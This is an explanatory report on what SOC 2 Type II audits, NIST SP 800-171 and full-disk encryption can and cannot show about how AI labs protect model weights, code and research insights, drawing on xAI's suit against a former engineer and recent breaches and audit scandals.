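# SOC 2 Type II, NIST SP 800-171 and endpoint encryption as protection for AI model intellectual property

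## What a lab has to protect, and the three controls

On 28 August 2025 xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a federal court in California, alleging that he had copied its trade secrets. Paragraph 23 of xAI's *Complaint* (2025) lists the company's measures for keeping such information secret. They include staff training, background checks, a dedicated security team and a written policy. The list also has three items with technical meanings: "achieving SOC 2, Type II compliance", adopting the "NIST 800-171 Rev.3 framework as a baseline", and securing employees' devices with software patches and "full disk encryption".

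In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accounting firm assesses a service provider's controls using the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' professional body. A Type II report gives the firm's opinion on whether those controls were suitably designed and worked over a stated period. NIST SP 800-171, published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, contains security requirements for contractors, universities and other organisations outside the federal government that hold Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). CUI is unclassified information that US law, regulation or government-wide policy requires them to safeguard. Full-disk encryption makes everything on a device's drive unreadable until an authorised user starts the device or signs in.

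### Control, framework, attestation and certification

Only full-disk encryption is a control in the strict sense, though people who work in security often call all three items "controls". A control is a measure that an organisation operates to reduce a risk, such as a lock on a server-room door or a rule that a second engineer must approve code changes. Full-disk encryption is either on or off on each laptop, and an administrator can check which.

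SP 800-171 is a framework, meaning a structured list of requirements. For example, it requires an organisation to limit who can access a system, but lets the organisation choose the settings and procedures. A company can adopt a framework simply by deciding to. xAI's phrase "as a baseline" does not make clear how many of the requirements the company met or whether anyone outside the company checked.

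An attestation, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, is an independent auditor's formal opinion on something that an organisation's management has asserted. A certification goes further because an outside body declares that an organisation meets a standard and issues a certificate, usually with an expiry date. Organisations can be certified this way against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. None of xAI's three items is a certification, although salespeople often call companies "SOC 2 certified". The auditor's opinion in a SOC 2 report can be unfavourable, or can come with a list of controls that failed during the period, so readers learn more from the report's contents than from its existence.

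Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, lists SOC 2 Type 2 in its compliance profile on the AWS marketplace. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported two intrusions affecting the company in October 2026. These facts are compatible because an accountant's opinion covers a past period and the systems inside a chosen boundary. The profile gives neither the dates nor the boundary.

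### The assets

xAI claims trade-secret protection for nearly everything it develops: "model weights, training data, tuning methods, system prompts, know-how, and more". For security purposes the size of each asset matters a good deal, and so does the number of people who need it in order to do their jobs.

| Asset | What it is | Rough size | Who needs it daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | Hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes | The servers that run the model, and the fairly small group who deploy it, study it or train it further |
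| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights and training state | Up to tens of terabytes each, with many per training run | The training run itself and the team in charge of it |
| Training code | The programs that prepare data, train the model and test it | Megabytes to a few gigabytes | Nearly every researcher and engineer |
| Training data | Text, images and other material, plus examples and ratings written by people | Tens of terabytes for text, far more with video | Data teams and the training run |
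| System prompts | Standing instructions that the lab places before each conversation | Kilobytes | Product teams and the staff who shape the model's behaviour |
| Algorithmic insights | Techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems | From one sentence to a few pages | Everyone who does research |

Labs seldom publish the size of their private models, so these figures are estimates, and those for weights and checkpoints come from arithmetic. The size of a weights file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes, usually one or two. Grok-1, an early xAI model whose weights the company released in March 2024, has 314 billion weights, or 314 gigabytes at one byte each. A trillion weights at two bytes each take two terabytes, which would fill a large laptop drive. Checkpoints that allow a training run to resume are larger, because common training methods also keep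 two running averages for every weight. At four bytes for each of those three numbers, a trillion-weight model needs 12 terabytes per checkpoint. Files like these normally stay in data centres, so encrypting employees' laptops does not protect them.

Weights are the asset a thief can use most directly. Training the strongest models costs billions of dollars, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that stolen weights could give others many of the same capabilities without that expense. The thief could also run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies to its commercial service. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that some safeguards are built into the weights themselves, but anyone who has the file can weaken those with further training. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that once a company publishes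 weights, nobody can recall them and the company can no longer monitor how people use them, and the same is true of stolen weights.

Training code is much smaller, and many more people handle it. A million lines at 40 characters each come to about 40 megabytes, which easily fits on a phone. Engineers read and edit code all day, often on laptops, and wide access makes the work faster. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters story from November 2026, OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The code's complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the shared one does not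 contain model weights.

Training data is bulky, and much of the raw text comes from the public web, where competitors can also collect it. The expensive parts are the choices about what to keep and the examples that paid specialists write, and these take up far less storage.

Algorithmic insights are the hardest asset to contain. A lab can keep its weights in one place and guard it, but insights are spread across source code, documents, chat messages, experimental systems and people's memories. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to convey one. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend to insights an approach that their research organisation, RAND, had developed for weights. They count 44 ways of attacking insights and conclude that computer security alone is insufficient.

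### Basic security vocabulary

Several terms recur in all three of xAI's items. Authentication is checking that a person or program is who it claims to be, for instance with a password and a physical security key. Authorisation determines what that person or program may then do, such as read one folder but not another. Least privilege is the principle of authorising only what the work requires. OpenAI's shared repository fell well short of that principle, going by how people familiar with the company's practices described it to Reuters.

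Logging means recording who did what on a system and when. Logs prevent nothing by themselves, but they help when a person or program reads them and can tell unusual events from ordinary ones.

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. Encryption at rest protects stored data, and full-disk encryption is one form of it. Ordinarily, it doesn't protect a file from users who have permission to open it, because the system decrypts the file and gives them a readable copy. Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network, for example between a laptop and a cloud server. Encryption in use protects data in memory during processing, using special hardware that decrypts the data only inside a sealed part of the chip. This matters for AI because a model's weights must stay in memory the whole time the model is running.

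### Three adversaries

An outsider starts with no permissions and has to acquire some, perhaps by exploiting a software flaw or by stealing credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that open a system. Outsiders can also get in through suppliers. Fireworks found on 6 October 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials, and on 24 October intruders reached its development machines through the cloud company that hosted them. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) sets out what customers said afterwards. Uber said that an attacker used its supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without triggering Uber's alerts. Most security software treats an attacker with valid credentials as their legitimate owner.

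Labs have had similar intrusions. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said that three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and from there reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities without entering the lab's systems, by training another model on its answers, a method known as distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Disk encryption does not prevent distillation, which does not require access to the weights.

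Someone who finds or steals a device has the hardware but usually not the password. Everything on the drive is at risk, including code, documents, downloaded chat files and saved sign-in tokens, which may give access to far more than the laptop contains. Full-disk encryption works better against this adversary than against any other, provided the device is locked or switched off.

An insider with legitimate access can copy files without stealing a password or a laptop. xAI alleges that Li, who it says had access to and responsibility for components across all of its technology, copied files from his company laptop. Authentication confirms that such a person is an employee, authorisation grants the access their job requires, and the encrypted drive unlocks when they sign in. Least privilege helps less the broader the job is, and an engineer on a small team may work on nearly everything.

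Employment alone does not put someone in this category. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that he had no authority to enter the room. He was closer to an outsider with respect to that room, and a locked door might have stopped him, but a lock like that does not keep engineers from the code they edit every day.

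### Publicly documented weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In November 2026, Fireworks confirmed that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). David describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights. This is the nearest thing to a confirmed case of weight theft, although the models belonged to customers of a hosting company and an incomplete set of weights may be of little use to anyone.

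The finding appears to hold for the frontier labs' own weights as of early December 2026. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer with the recorder had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. In December the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level scale, which suggests they remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the report, the newspaper gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

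Meta's first LLaMA model leaked onto file-sharing networks in March 2023, shortly after Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. The Mistral leaker worked for an organization that had permission to hold the model, and the LLaMA leaker probably did too.

The public record is also a poor guide to what spies have stolen. An intelligence service that copied a lab's weights would gain nothing by announcing it, and the lab might not notice. Thefts of documents have been easier to prove in court. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology.

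## Obtaining and reading a SOC 2 Type II report

The SOC 2 Type II report is the only one of the three items on xAI's list that must involve someone outside the company. How much a reader can learn from it about the safety of model weights depends heavily on choices the lab makes before the auditor arrives.

### How an examination proceeds

Management starts by describing the system, which in SOC 2 means the software, computers, people, procedures and data behind a service that customers use, such as a chatbot for businesses. The description also states what the company has promised those customers. According to the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), the American Institute of CPAs' text that auditors apply, such commitments generally appear in contracts, service agreements or public statements. An AI company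 might promise to keep customers' conversations confidential and delete them after 30 days.

Management then chooses which of five categories the examination will cover: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately), confidentiality or privacy. Security is effectively required because its criteria, called the "common criteria", also apply to the other four. The AICPA defines confidentiality broadly enough to include trade secrets, intellectual property and information intended only for a company's own staff, but a lab can obtain a Type II report that doesn't cover it.

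Next, management designs controls that meet the criteria, or writes down the ones it already has. Some companies pay an accountant for a readiness assessment, a practice examination that ends in recommendations but no opinion. An accountant who also designs or installs the client's information systems may lose the independence required for a later examination.

In a SOC 2 Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the company's description of its system and on whether the controls suit their purpose, usually as of a single date. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, typically three months to a year, and describes each test and its result.

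Suppose a company requires IT staff to close a departing employee's accounts within one working day. For a Type I report, the auditor reads the procedure and confirms that it exists. For a Type II report, the auditor gets a list of everyone who left during the audit period, picks some of them and compares their last days with when their accounts were closed. A company that wrote the procedure last week could obtain a Type I report but would have to wait for a Type II.

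At the end, management signs a written assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls were suitable and worked. The auditor's opinion covers the same points and provides "reasonable assurance," not a guarantee, that the company met its commitments.

xAI uses the word "compliance", which accountants never use in SOC 2 examinations, according to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026).

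### The criteria that bear on theft

The table paraphrases the seven criteria that matter most to a company worried about someone copying its model. Those whose numbers begin with CC are common criteria, and the two that begin with C1 belong to the confidentiality category. The controls and tests are examples of what a lab and its auditor might choose.

| Criterion | What it covers | A control that a lab might write | How an auditor could test it |
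|---|---|---|---|
| CC6.1 | Software and system design that protect information from unauthorised access | Staff need a physical security key to open the code repository | Inspect the settings and try to sign in without a key |
| CC6.2 | Authorising users before giving them credentials, and removing credentials when authorisation ends | IT closes a leaver's accounts within one working day | Compare a sample of departures with account records |
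| CC6.3 | Granting, changing and removing access according to role, with least privilege and separation of duties in mind | Managers review every quarter who can read model storage | Read the reviews and check that unneeded access disappeared |
| CC6.7 | Restricting the transmission, movement and removal of information to authorised users and processes | Laptops do not write to USB drives | Try it on a sample of laptops |
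| CC7.2 | Monitoring systems for anomalies that suggest malicious acts, disasters or errors, and analysing them | An analyst investigates unusually large downloads within a day | Follow a sample of alerts through to the analyst's notes |
| C1.1 | Identifying and maintaining confidential information | The lab keeps an inventory of restricted files and their locations | Compare the inventory with what is in storage |
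| C1.2 | Disposing of confidential information | Staff delete restricted files when their retention period ends | Check deletion records against the storage system |

CC6.2 and CC6.3 mainly cover giving the right people access and removing it on time. A company can fully meet both while an insider with legitimate access copies files.

CC6.7 comes closer to addressing copying, but it restricts the movement of information to "authorized" users, and management decides who those are. A careful lab would grant permission to read code separately from permission to send it elsewhere. The AICPA's guidance on CC7.2 addresses the insider problem by suggesting that detection be designed to catch, among other things, "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel".

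The confidentiality category adds less protection against theft than its name suggests. The guidance under C1.1 covers identifying confidential information, deciding how long to keep it and protecting it from destruction during that time. C1.2 covers disposing of it afterwards. The protections against theft are in the common criteria. Including the confidentiality category does give a reason to apply those protections to confidential information, because the auditor then has to consider the company's objectives for keeping it confidential.

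#### Points of focus and company-written controls

The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion, which are characteristics for management and auditors to consider. Those for CC6.7 include data loss prevention (DLP) software and processes, and encryption of removable media. Those for CC6.1 include encrypting stored data where the company's risk assessment makes that appropriate.

Points of focus are not requirements, though people preparing for an examination can easily mistake them for requirements. The AICPA states that using the criteria does not require anyone to assess whether each point of focus is addressed, and management may adapt or replace a point. That remained true after a revision in 2022. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the criteria themselves did not change, though the revised points of focus now mention recovering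 devices such as laptops. According to the accounting firm Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the test is whether the company's own controls materially meet the criteria.

A lab without DLP software could therefore satisfy CC6.7 another way, perhaps by blocking personal cloud storage sites. It could also receive a favourable opinion with some laptops unencrypted, if the auditor accepted its reasons. A SOC 2 Type II report, the first item on xAI's list, is therefore not enough to establish the third, endpoint encryption.

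Companies also set the standard by which the auditor tests them. If one lab promises to close departing staff's accounts within one working day and another allows 30 days, an account that stays open for a week counts as a failure only at the first lab. The auditor must also judge whether the design is suitable and should reject an absurd time limit, but a wide range of limits can still pass. The number of failures in their reports is therefore a poor way to compare two companies, since the stricter one may well have more.

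Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* still used the 2022 text, obtained from the AICPA on 1 November 2026. The wording may change, since the AICPA has proposed updates to the criteria and is taking comments until mid-January, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

### What lies inside the boundary

SOC reports began in 2011 as a way for accountants to examine the controls that companies such as cloud providers and payroll processors have over their customers' data. A business that sends its salary records to a payroll processor wants to know whether those records are safe, but has little reason to care how well the processor guards its own inventions.

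That origin still governs how auditors apply the criteria, many of which end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's commitments to customers and its system requirements, meaning how the system must function to keep those commitments and follow relevant laws and industry guidelines. It gives the example of CC6.4, under which a company limits physical access to places like data centres to meet its commitments, and the auditor applies the criterion only to the systems in scope.

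On the same reading, CC6.7 covers the movement of information whose loss would break a promise. That clearly includes documents a customer uploads to a chatbot, but it may not include an unreleased model unless the lab has promised someone that it will protect the model.

If a lab sells access to one model while training the next, its system description should cover the web servers, the customer database, the machines that run the released model and the staff who administer them. The released model's weights are stored on some of those machines, so controls there protect the weights too, even if the lab has promised customers nothing about them. But the research cluster, checkpoints, experiment results and documents in which researchers record algorithmic insights are not used to serve customers. Management can leave them outside the boundary without misleading anyone, provided that the description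 is accurate.

A shared code repository is harder to classify as in or out of scope. It holds the code for the service, so the auditor would want to know who can change that code and who approves the changes. But whether hundreds of engineers can read the training code in the same repository may have no bearing on any promise to customers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advise auditors who obtain a SOC 2 Type II report to confirm that the audit's scope includes model training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A SOC 2 auditor does not have to follow these guidelines, but anyone judging a lab's claim can make the same check.

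#### Widening the boundary

A lab can bring more of its work into a SOC 2 examination. If it uses its research cluster to adapt models to paying customers' data, the cluster is part of a service and belongs in the system description. The lab could also commit in writing to protect the weights for a business partner, such as a cloud company that resells its models, and the auditor could then test against that commitment. In either case, the system description should name the cluster or storage system, because an auditor can test very little based on a general statement that the company protects its intellectual property.

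The AICPA's SOC for Cybersecurity examination may suit a lab's own secrets better than SOC 2. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, a table on the US Department of Labor's website, sets out the differences. Any organisation can have a SOC for Cybersecurity examination, whether or not it sells services, and the examination generally covers the whole organisation's security programme. Management sets the objectives, which could include keeping model weights secret, and is responsible for all the controls in the programme, including those that suppliers operate. The report is suitable for the general public.

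It also has weaknesses. Management may limit the scope to a single business unit, and the report leaves out the detailed tests and results that make a Type II report useful. Customers also tend to ask for SOC 2, so a lab has a commercial reason to pay for that first. A reader who cares about the lab's secrets could reasonably ask for both.

### Reading the report

A Type II report consists of management's description of the system, management's assertion, the auditor's opinion, and the auditor's tests and their results. The AICPA restricts its use to the company and others who understand the system well enough, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and regulators. A company usually asks for a confidentiality agreement before sharing the report. The public may read a SOC 3 report, which includes the auditor's opinion on how well the controls worked but does not describe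 the tests.

The auditor's opinion is the quickest part of the report to read and the best place to start. An unqualified opinion means the auditor agrees with management's assertion. A qualified opinion means the auditor agrees except on a stated matter, such as the removal of access. An adverse opinion means the problems are serious and widespread, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to decide. The same pages list the categories and dates the audit covers. If security is the only category listed, the lab did not include confidentiality in the audit.

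**The system boundary.** The reader should check the description against a list of the lab's assets, including the training clusters, the storage that holds weights and checkpoints, the code repository and the researchers' laptops. If one is missing, it is safest to assume that the auditor did not examine it. The description should also include the company's promises, and EY notes that referring readers to descriptions published elsewhere is often insufficient. The 2022 guidance also addresses when a company should disclose security frameworks it has adopted, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. If a lab tells customers that it follows SP 800-171 but the report does not mention this, it is worth asking why.

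AI labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies. Management can include such a supplier's controls in the examination (the inclusive method) or leave them out (the carve-out method). With a carve-out, the auditor does not test controls over the supplier's data centre guards or server technicians, so the reader needs the supplier's own report for the same months. The lab's report should still contain controls for monitoring suppliers, under criterion CC9.2. The second Fireworks AI intrusion came through a supplier of this kind.

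An exception is a case in which a test found that a control did not work, for example "2 of 25 accounts closed after the deadline". It does not automatically lead to a qualified opinion, because the auditor may decide that other controls meet the same criterion. Someone who reads only the opinion will therefore miss such exceptions. For model theft, exceptions under CC6.2, CC6.3, CC6.7 and CC7.2 deserve the most attention. One unmonitored storage system that holds model checkpoints can matter more than a dozen employees completing security training late.

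A company's management usually responds to each exception in the report, but the auditor does not normally test these responses. A useful response gives the cause, the repair and its date. If an account stayed open too long, the company should also state whether anyone used it during that time. Comparing the response with the following year's test results is the easiest way to check whether the repair worked.

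**Complementary customer controls.** Some of a company's controls work only if customers do their part, and the report lists what the company expects of them. For example, customers may have to keep access keys secret or remove former employees' access. Most of these duties protect the customer's data rather than the company's secrets. They become important when a customer or partner holds a copy of the weights, as the early customer did in the Mistral leak. Mistral's auditor would not ordinarily have tested how that customer controlled its staff.

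A SOC 2 Type II report covers a fixed period, so a report for the year to 30 June 2026 is no evidence about a download in July. To cover the gap until the next report, management may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but this is the company's own statement, which the auditor does not verify. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, by the law firm Jackson Lewis, recommends asking what has changed since the report, including infrastructure, suppliers and the security team. An AI lab's report can become outdated quickly, because a new training cluster may open between examinations.

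### What a sample of 25 can show

Auditors rarely check every time that a control operated, and 25 is a common sample size for controls that operate often. For example, an auditor might pick 25 of the people who left during the year and find that the company closed all their accounts on time. But if the company had closed 5% of all leavers' accounts late, a random sample of 25 would still include no late closures about 28% of the time.

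If removals were late for a share *p* of departures, the chance that a random sample of 25 would include no late removals is (1 − *p*)^25. An auditor would miss the problem about 28% of the time if 5% of removals were late, and about 60% of the time if 2% were late.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one late removal, the auditor would need to test 59 removals if 5% were late and 149 if 2% were late. A sample of 25 with no late removals is strong evidence only against failure rates above roughly 11%.

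The formula treats the list of leavers as very long. With a shorter list, the chance of missing all the late removals is slightly lower. If 200 people left and ten were removed late, it falls from 28% to 25%. The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor chose at random from a complete list. If human resources supplied a list of employees and forgot contractors, checking every name on it would not test any contractors. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines advise auditors to check an inventory of models against other records, such as logs of training jobs, before choosing a sample from it. An auditor could likewise check the list of leavers against payroll and contractor invoices.

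Automated controls need less sampling than manual ones. If a setting blocks laptops from writing to USB drives, the auditor can test it once and then check whether anyone changed it during the audit period. This is one reason for a lab to automate the controls it relies on most, although somebody still has to check that the setting reaches every laptop.

Sampling is much better at finding repeated lapses than a single theft. If one of the 200 leavers kept an open account and used it to take code, a sample of 25 would have a one-in-eight chance of including that person. Even then, the auditor would see that the account was removed late but would not necessarily look for the copying.

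### The quality of the audits

The arithmetic also holds only if someone actually tested the 25 removals. The Journal of Accountancy's February article described a market in which dozens of software vendors offer SOC 2 in weeks or even hours. Their tools save work by letting auditors collect evidence directly from a client's systems instead of asking for screenshots. But most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot give the opinion, so some send clients to a network of accounting firms, often small ones.

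Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from some of these firms are identical apart from the client's logo. According to the article, rushed examiners may also rely too much on inquiry, meaning they take the client's word. Schellman and the other firms in the article compete with the cheap providers, so they have an interest in criticizing them. The vendors argue that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

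In spring 2026, the start-up Delve faced much more serious accusations. Founded in 2023, it sold software that automated the preparation of SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents, and had reached a valuation of $300 million. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reported on anonymous articles by someone who claimed to be a former client. The writer alleged that Delve had generated fake compliance reports and that its "US-based auditors" were shells for dubious foreign firms. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported allegations that Delve had issued identical audit reports and fabricated evidence of security controls.

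Delve's founders denied the allegations. In a video on 3 April they called the articles a "coordinated smear campaign" that mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. The company said its reports were similar because they used standard industry templates. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

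According to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve removed substandard audit firms from its network and offered clients free repeat audits. Its chief executive said that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve thus conceded that some of the auditing was not good enough, but it did not admit fraud. The Tech named no frontier lab among Delve's clients.

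The AICPA has tightened its peer reviews, in which accountants inspect other accounting firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert in which the AICPA told reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the problem. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may select several examinations, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's.

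If the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work did not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its procedures or let an outsider review its completed examinations. AICPA staff also planned, from 1 June, to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work. These measures should help, but peer reviewers examine reports that customers have already received.

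Someone relying on a lab's report can do part of this work sooner. The opinion names the auditor, so the reader can ask for the firm's latest peer review and find out how many people it employs and how many SOC 2 reports it signs each year. In the test descriptions, "Inquired of management" is weak evidence if no inspection or repeat test accompanies it. Jackson Lewis adds that a finding of "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make readers curious. At an AI lab, the risk assessment and the controls ought to mention models, training data or the people who have access to them. If the same text could describe a payroll company, the auditor probably did not examine how the lab protects its weights.

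## Applying NIST SP 800-171 to a lab's own secrets

SOC 2 auditors test the controls a company has written for itself. SP 800-171 leaves a company less choice because NIST wrote the requirements, though many of them contain blanks that a lab adopting the standard by choice fills in itself. NIST designed the requirements to keep information confidential, which is what a lab wants for its weights and code.

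### Where the requirements come from

US agencies must follow NIST's standards when they keep controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own systems. They often share CUI, for instance by sending technical drawings to a company that makes aircraft parts, and their duty to protect it continues. *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-171 Rev. 3; Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out how such a company should protect the information, and agencies write these requirements into their contracts.

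NIST derived the list from SP 800-53, its much larger catalogue of controls for government systems. It started with the catalogue's "moderate baseline", which is for systems where a breach would cause serious harm. The "high baseline" is for systems where the harm would be severe or catastrophic. NIST then removed controls that are mainly the government's job, do little for confidentiality or duplicate others. It dropped most contingency planning controls because their purpose is to keep systems running, but it kept the protection of backups.

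The focus on confidentiality in SP 800-171 suits a lab, but its starting point, the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, suits a lab less, since a lab could reasonably call the theft of its best weights catastrophic. Only the high baseline includes SP 800-53's control for spotting atypical use of accounts, and no baseline includes its control on preventing exfiltration across a network boundary. The control that calls for an insider threat programme belongs to the programme management family, which NIST left out of SP 800-171 because it is not part of any baseline. A lab could therefore meet every requirement in SP 800-171 without adopting any of these controls.

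### Revision 3, Revision 2 and the Pentagon

NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024. It has 17 families of requirements, such as access control, personnel security, and audit and accountability, up from 14 in Revision 2. The number of requirements fell from 110 to 97, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). NIST merged many requirements, so the lower count does not make the standard weaker. For example, Revision 2 had a separate requirement to encrypt remote connections, which is now covered by a general encryption requirement, 03.13.08. Many requirements in Revision 3 also have several parts, and 03.01.01, on accounts, has eight.

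A more important change for labs is the organization-defined parameter, a value (such as a time limit) that a requirement leaves blank. NIST does not supply these values. A federal agency may set them, and if none does, the organization must choose its own. Once set, a value becomes part of the requirement.

Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171 required encryption software that had passed testing under the government's FIPS 140 standard. Revision 3 requires "organization-defined types of cryptography" and recommends FIPS-validated products only in the accompanying discussion. Like the points of focus in SOC 2, these discussions are not binding.

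Pentagon contracts still use Revision 2. The Pentagon checks that contractors protect government information through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, whose Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of Revision 2. According to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the department, formerly the Department of Defense, will adopt Revision 3 through future rulemaking. Until then, contractors may implement Revision 3 only if they use the values that the Pentagon published in April 2025 and close any gaps with Revision 2. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* describe a proposed rule on CUI that would move federal contracts generally towards Revision 3.

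Checks on contractors have become lighter. The Pentagon had planned to phase in assessments by outside firms from 10 November 2026 but suspended that step on 13 July. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reported that a 3 September memo required contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from contracts. Contractors now assess themselves, and the government assesses a selected few. The suspension was still in force when small contractors testified in Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

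xAI's complaint names Revision 3, so a CMMC result could not confirm its claim. CMMC can also mislead in another way. A lab with defence contracts may have a genuine CMMC status for a small, isolated system that holds government documents, while its weights are somewhere else entirely. The Pentagon does not publish a list of results, but a company can print its status and share it. Anyone who receives such a printout should ask which systems it covers.

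### Adopting the standard voluntarily

NIST allows any organisation to use SP 800-171 voluntarily. A lab's weights are not normally CUI, because the lab did not create them for the government. The lab therefore has to read "CUI" as "our secrets" throughout and decide what those are. The National Archives keeps a registry of CUI categories, and a lab needs its own list, clear enough for an engineer to tell whether a file is covered.

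Defence contractors have found this step difficult even with a registry. At the November hearing, witnesses said inconsistent marking can lead companies to secure entire packages of data when only a small part needs it. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a manufacturer in Georgia, said engineering drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted" without losing details that suppliers need. Training code is also hard to separate, because a valuable technique may occupy a few lines in a file that hundreds of people use. Marking the whole repository as secret would bring nearly every engineer's laptop under the rules, but marking only a few folders would probably miss the same technique in someone's notes or chat messages.

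The lab then draws the system boundary. The requirements apply to components that process, store or transmit the protected information, and to those that protect such components. A research cluster that a SOC 2 description could leave out is therefore in scope if it holds a secret checkpoint, as are the servers that handle its sign-ins. NIST lets organisations limit the scope by isolating the information on a separate part of the network. This works well for weights, which few people need to handle directly, but badly for code. A lab could therefore say it had adopted SP 800-171 when only its weight storage met the requirements.

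After filling in the parameters, the lab writes a system security plan under requirement 03.15.02. The plan describes the system, the types of information in it, the threats that concern the lab and the safeguards in place or planned. A lab worried about insiders with legitimate access should name them among the threats, because an assessor can then ask which safeguards address them.

The security plan also records lasting exceptions, such as a specialised machine that cannot run the required software. Temporary gaps go into a plan of action under 03.12.02. For example, a lab might write that its cluster does not yet record which user opened a checkpoint, and that an engineer will fix this by March. Under CMMC Level 2, contractors must close such items within 180 days and cannot defer certain critical requirements. Neither limit applies to a lab acting voluntarily, so it is worth checking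 when each item entered the plan.

#### Assessing the result

*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (SP 800-171A; Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) provides a procedure for assessing each requirement. The procedure divides the requirement into statements that an assessor can find true or false. If the requirement has a parameter, the assessor first determines whether the organisation has defined it.

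Requirement 03.01.06, for example, restricts privileged accounts, such as those administrators use, to people or roles that the organisation names. A lab might name its eight-person infrastructure team. The assessor confirms that the lab has named who may hold these accounts, then checks whether anyone else has one and whether the eight use ordinary accounts for ordinary work.

NIST's three assessment methods are to examine documents, settings and records, to interview staff, and to test mechanisms by trying them. In this example, assessors could compare the list of privileged accounts with the team's roster, ask an administrator how new accounts are created, and try to run an administrator's command from an ordinary account. They mark each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and the second result may just mean that they lacked enough information.

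SP 800-171A does not specify how many methods an assessor must use or how many items to check. An organisation may decide what evidence is enough to support its claim of compliance, so a lab that mainly read its own policies could report that it satisfies all 97 requirements, just as a lab that tested its systems could. An assessment report should therefore list the method behind each finding, and findings about access to weights and code deserve little confidence if no test supports them.

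#### When nobody has to check

No federal agency is involved when a lab adopts SP 800-171 for its own secrets. The lab decides what to protect, sets the values the standard leaves open, and can assess itself or hire an outside assessor. It does not have to show anyone the result.

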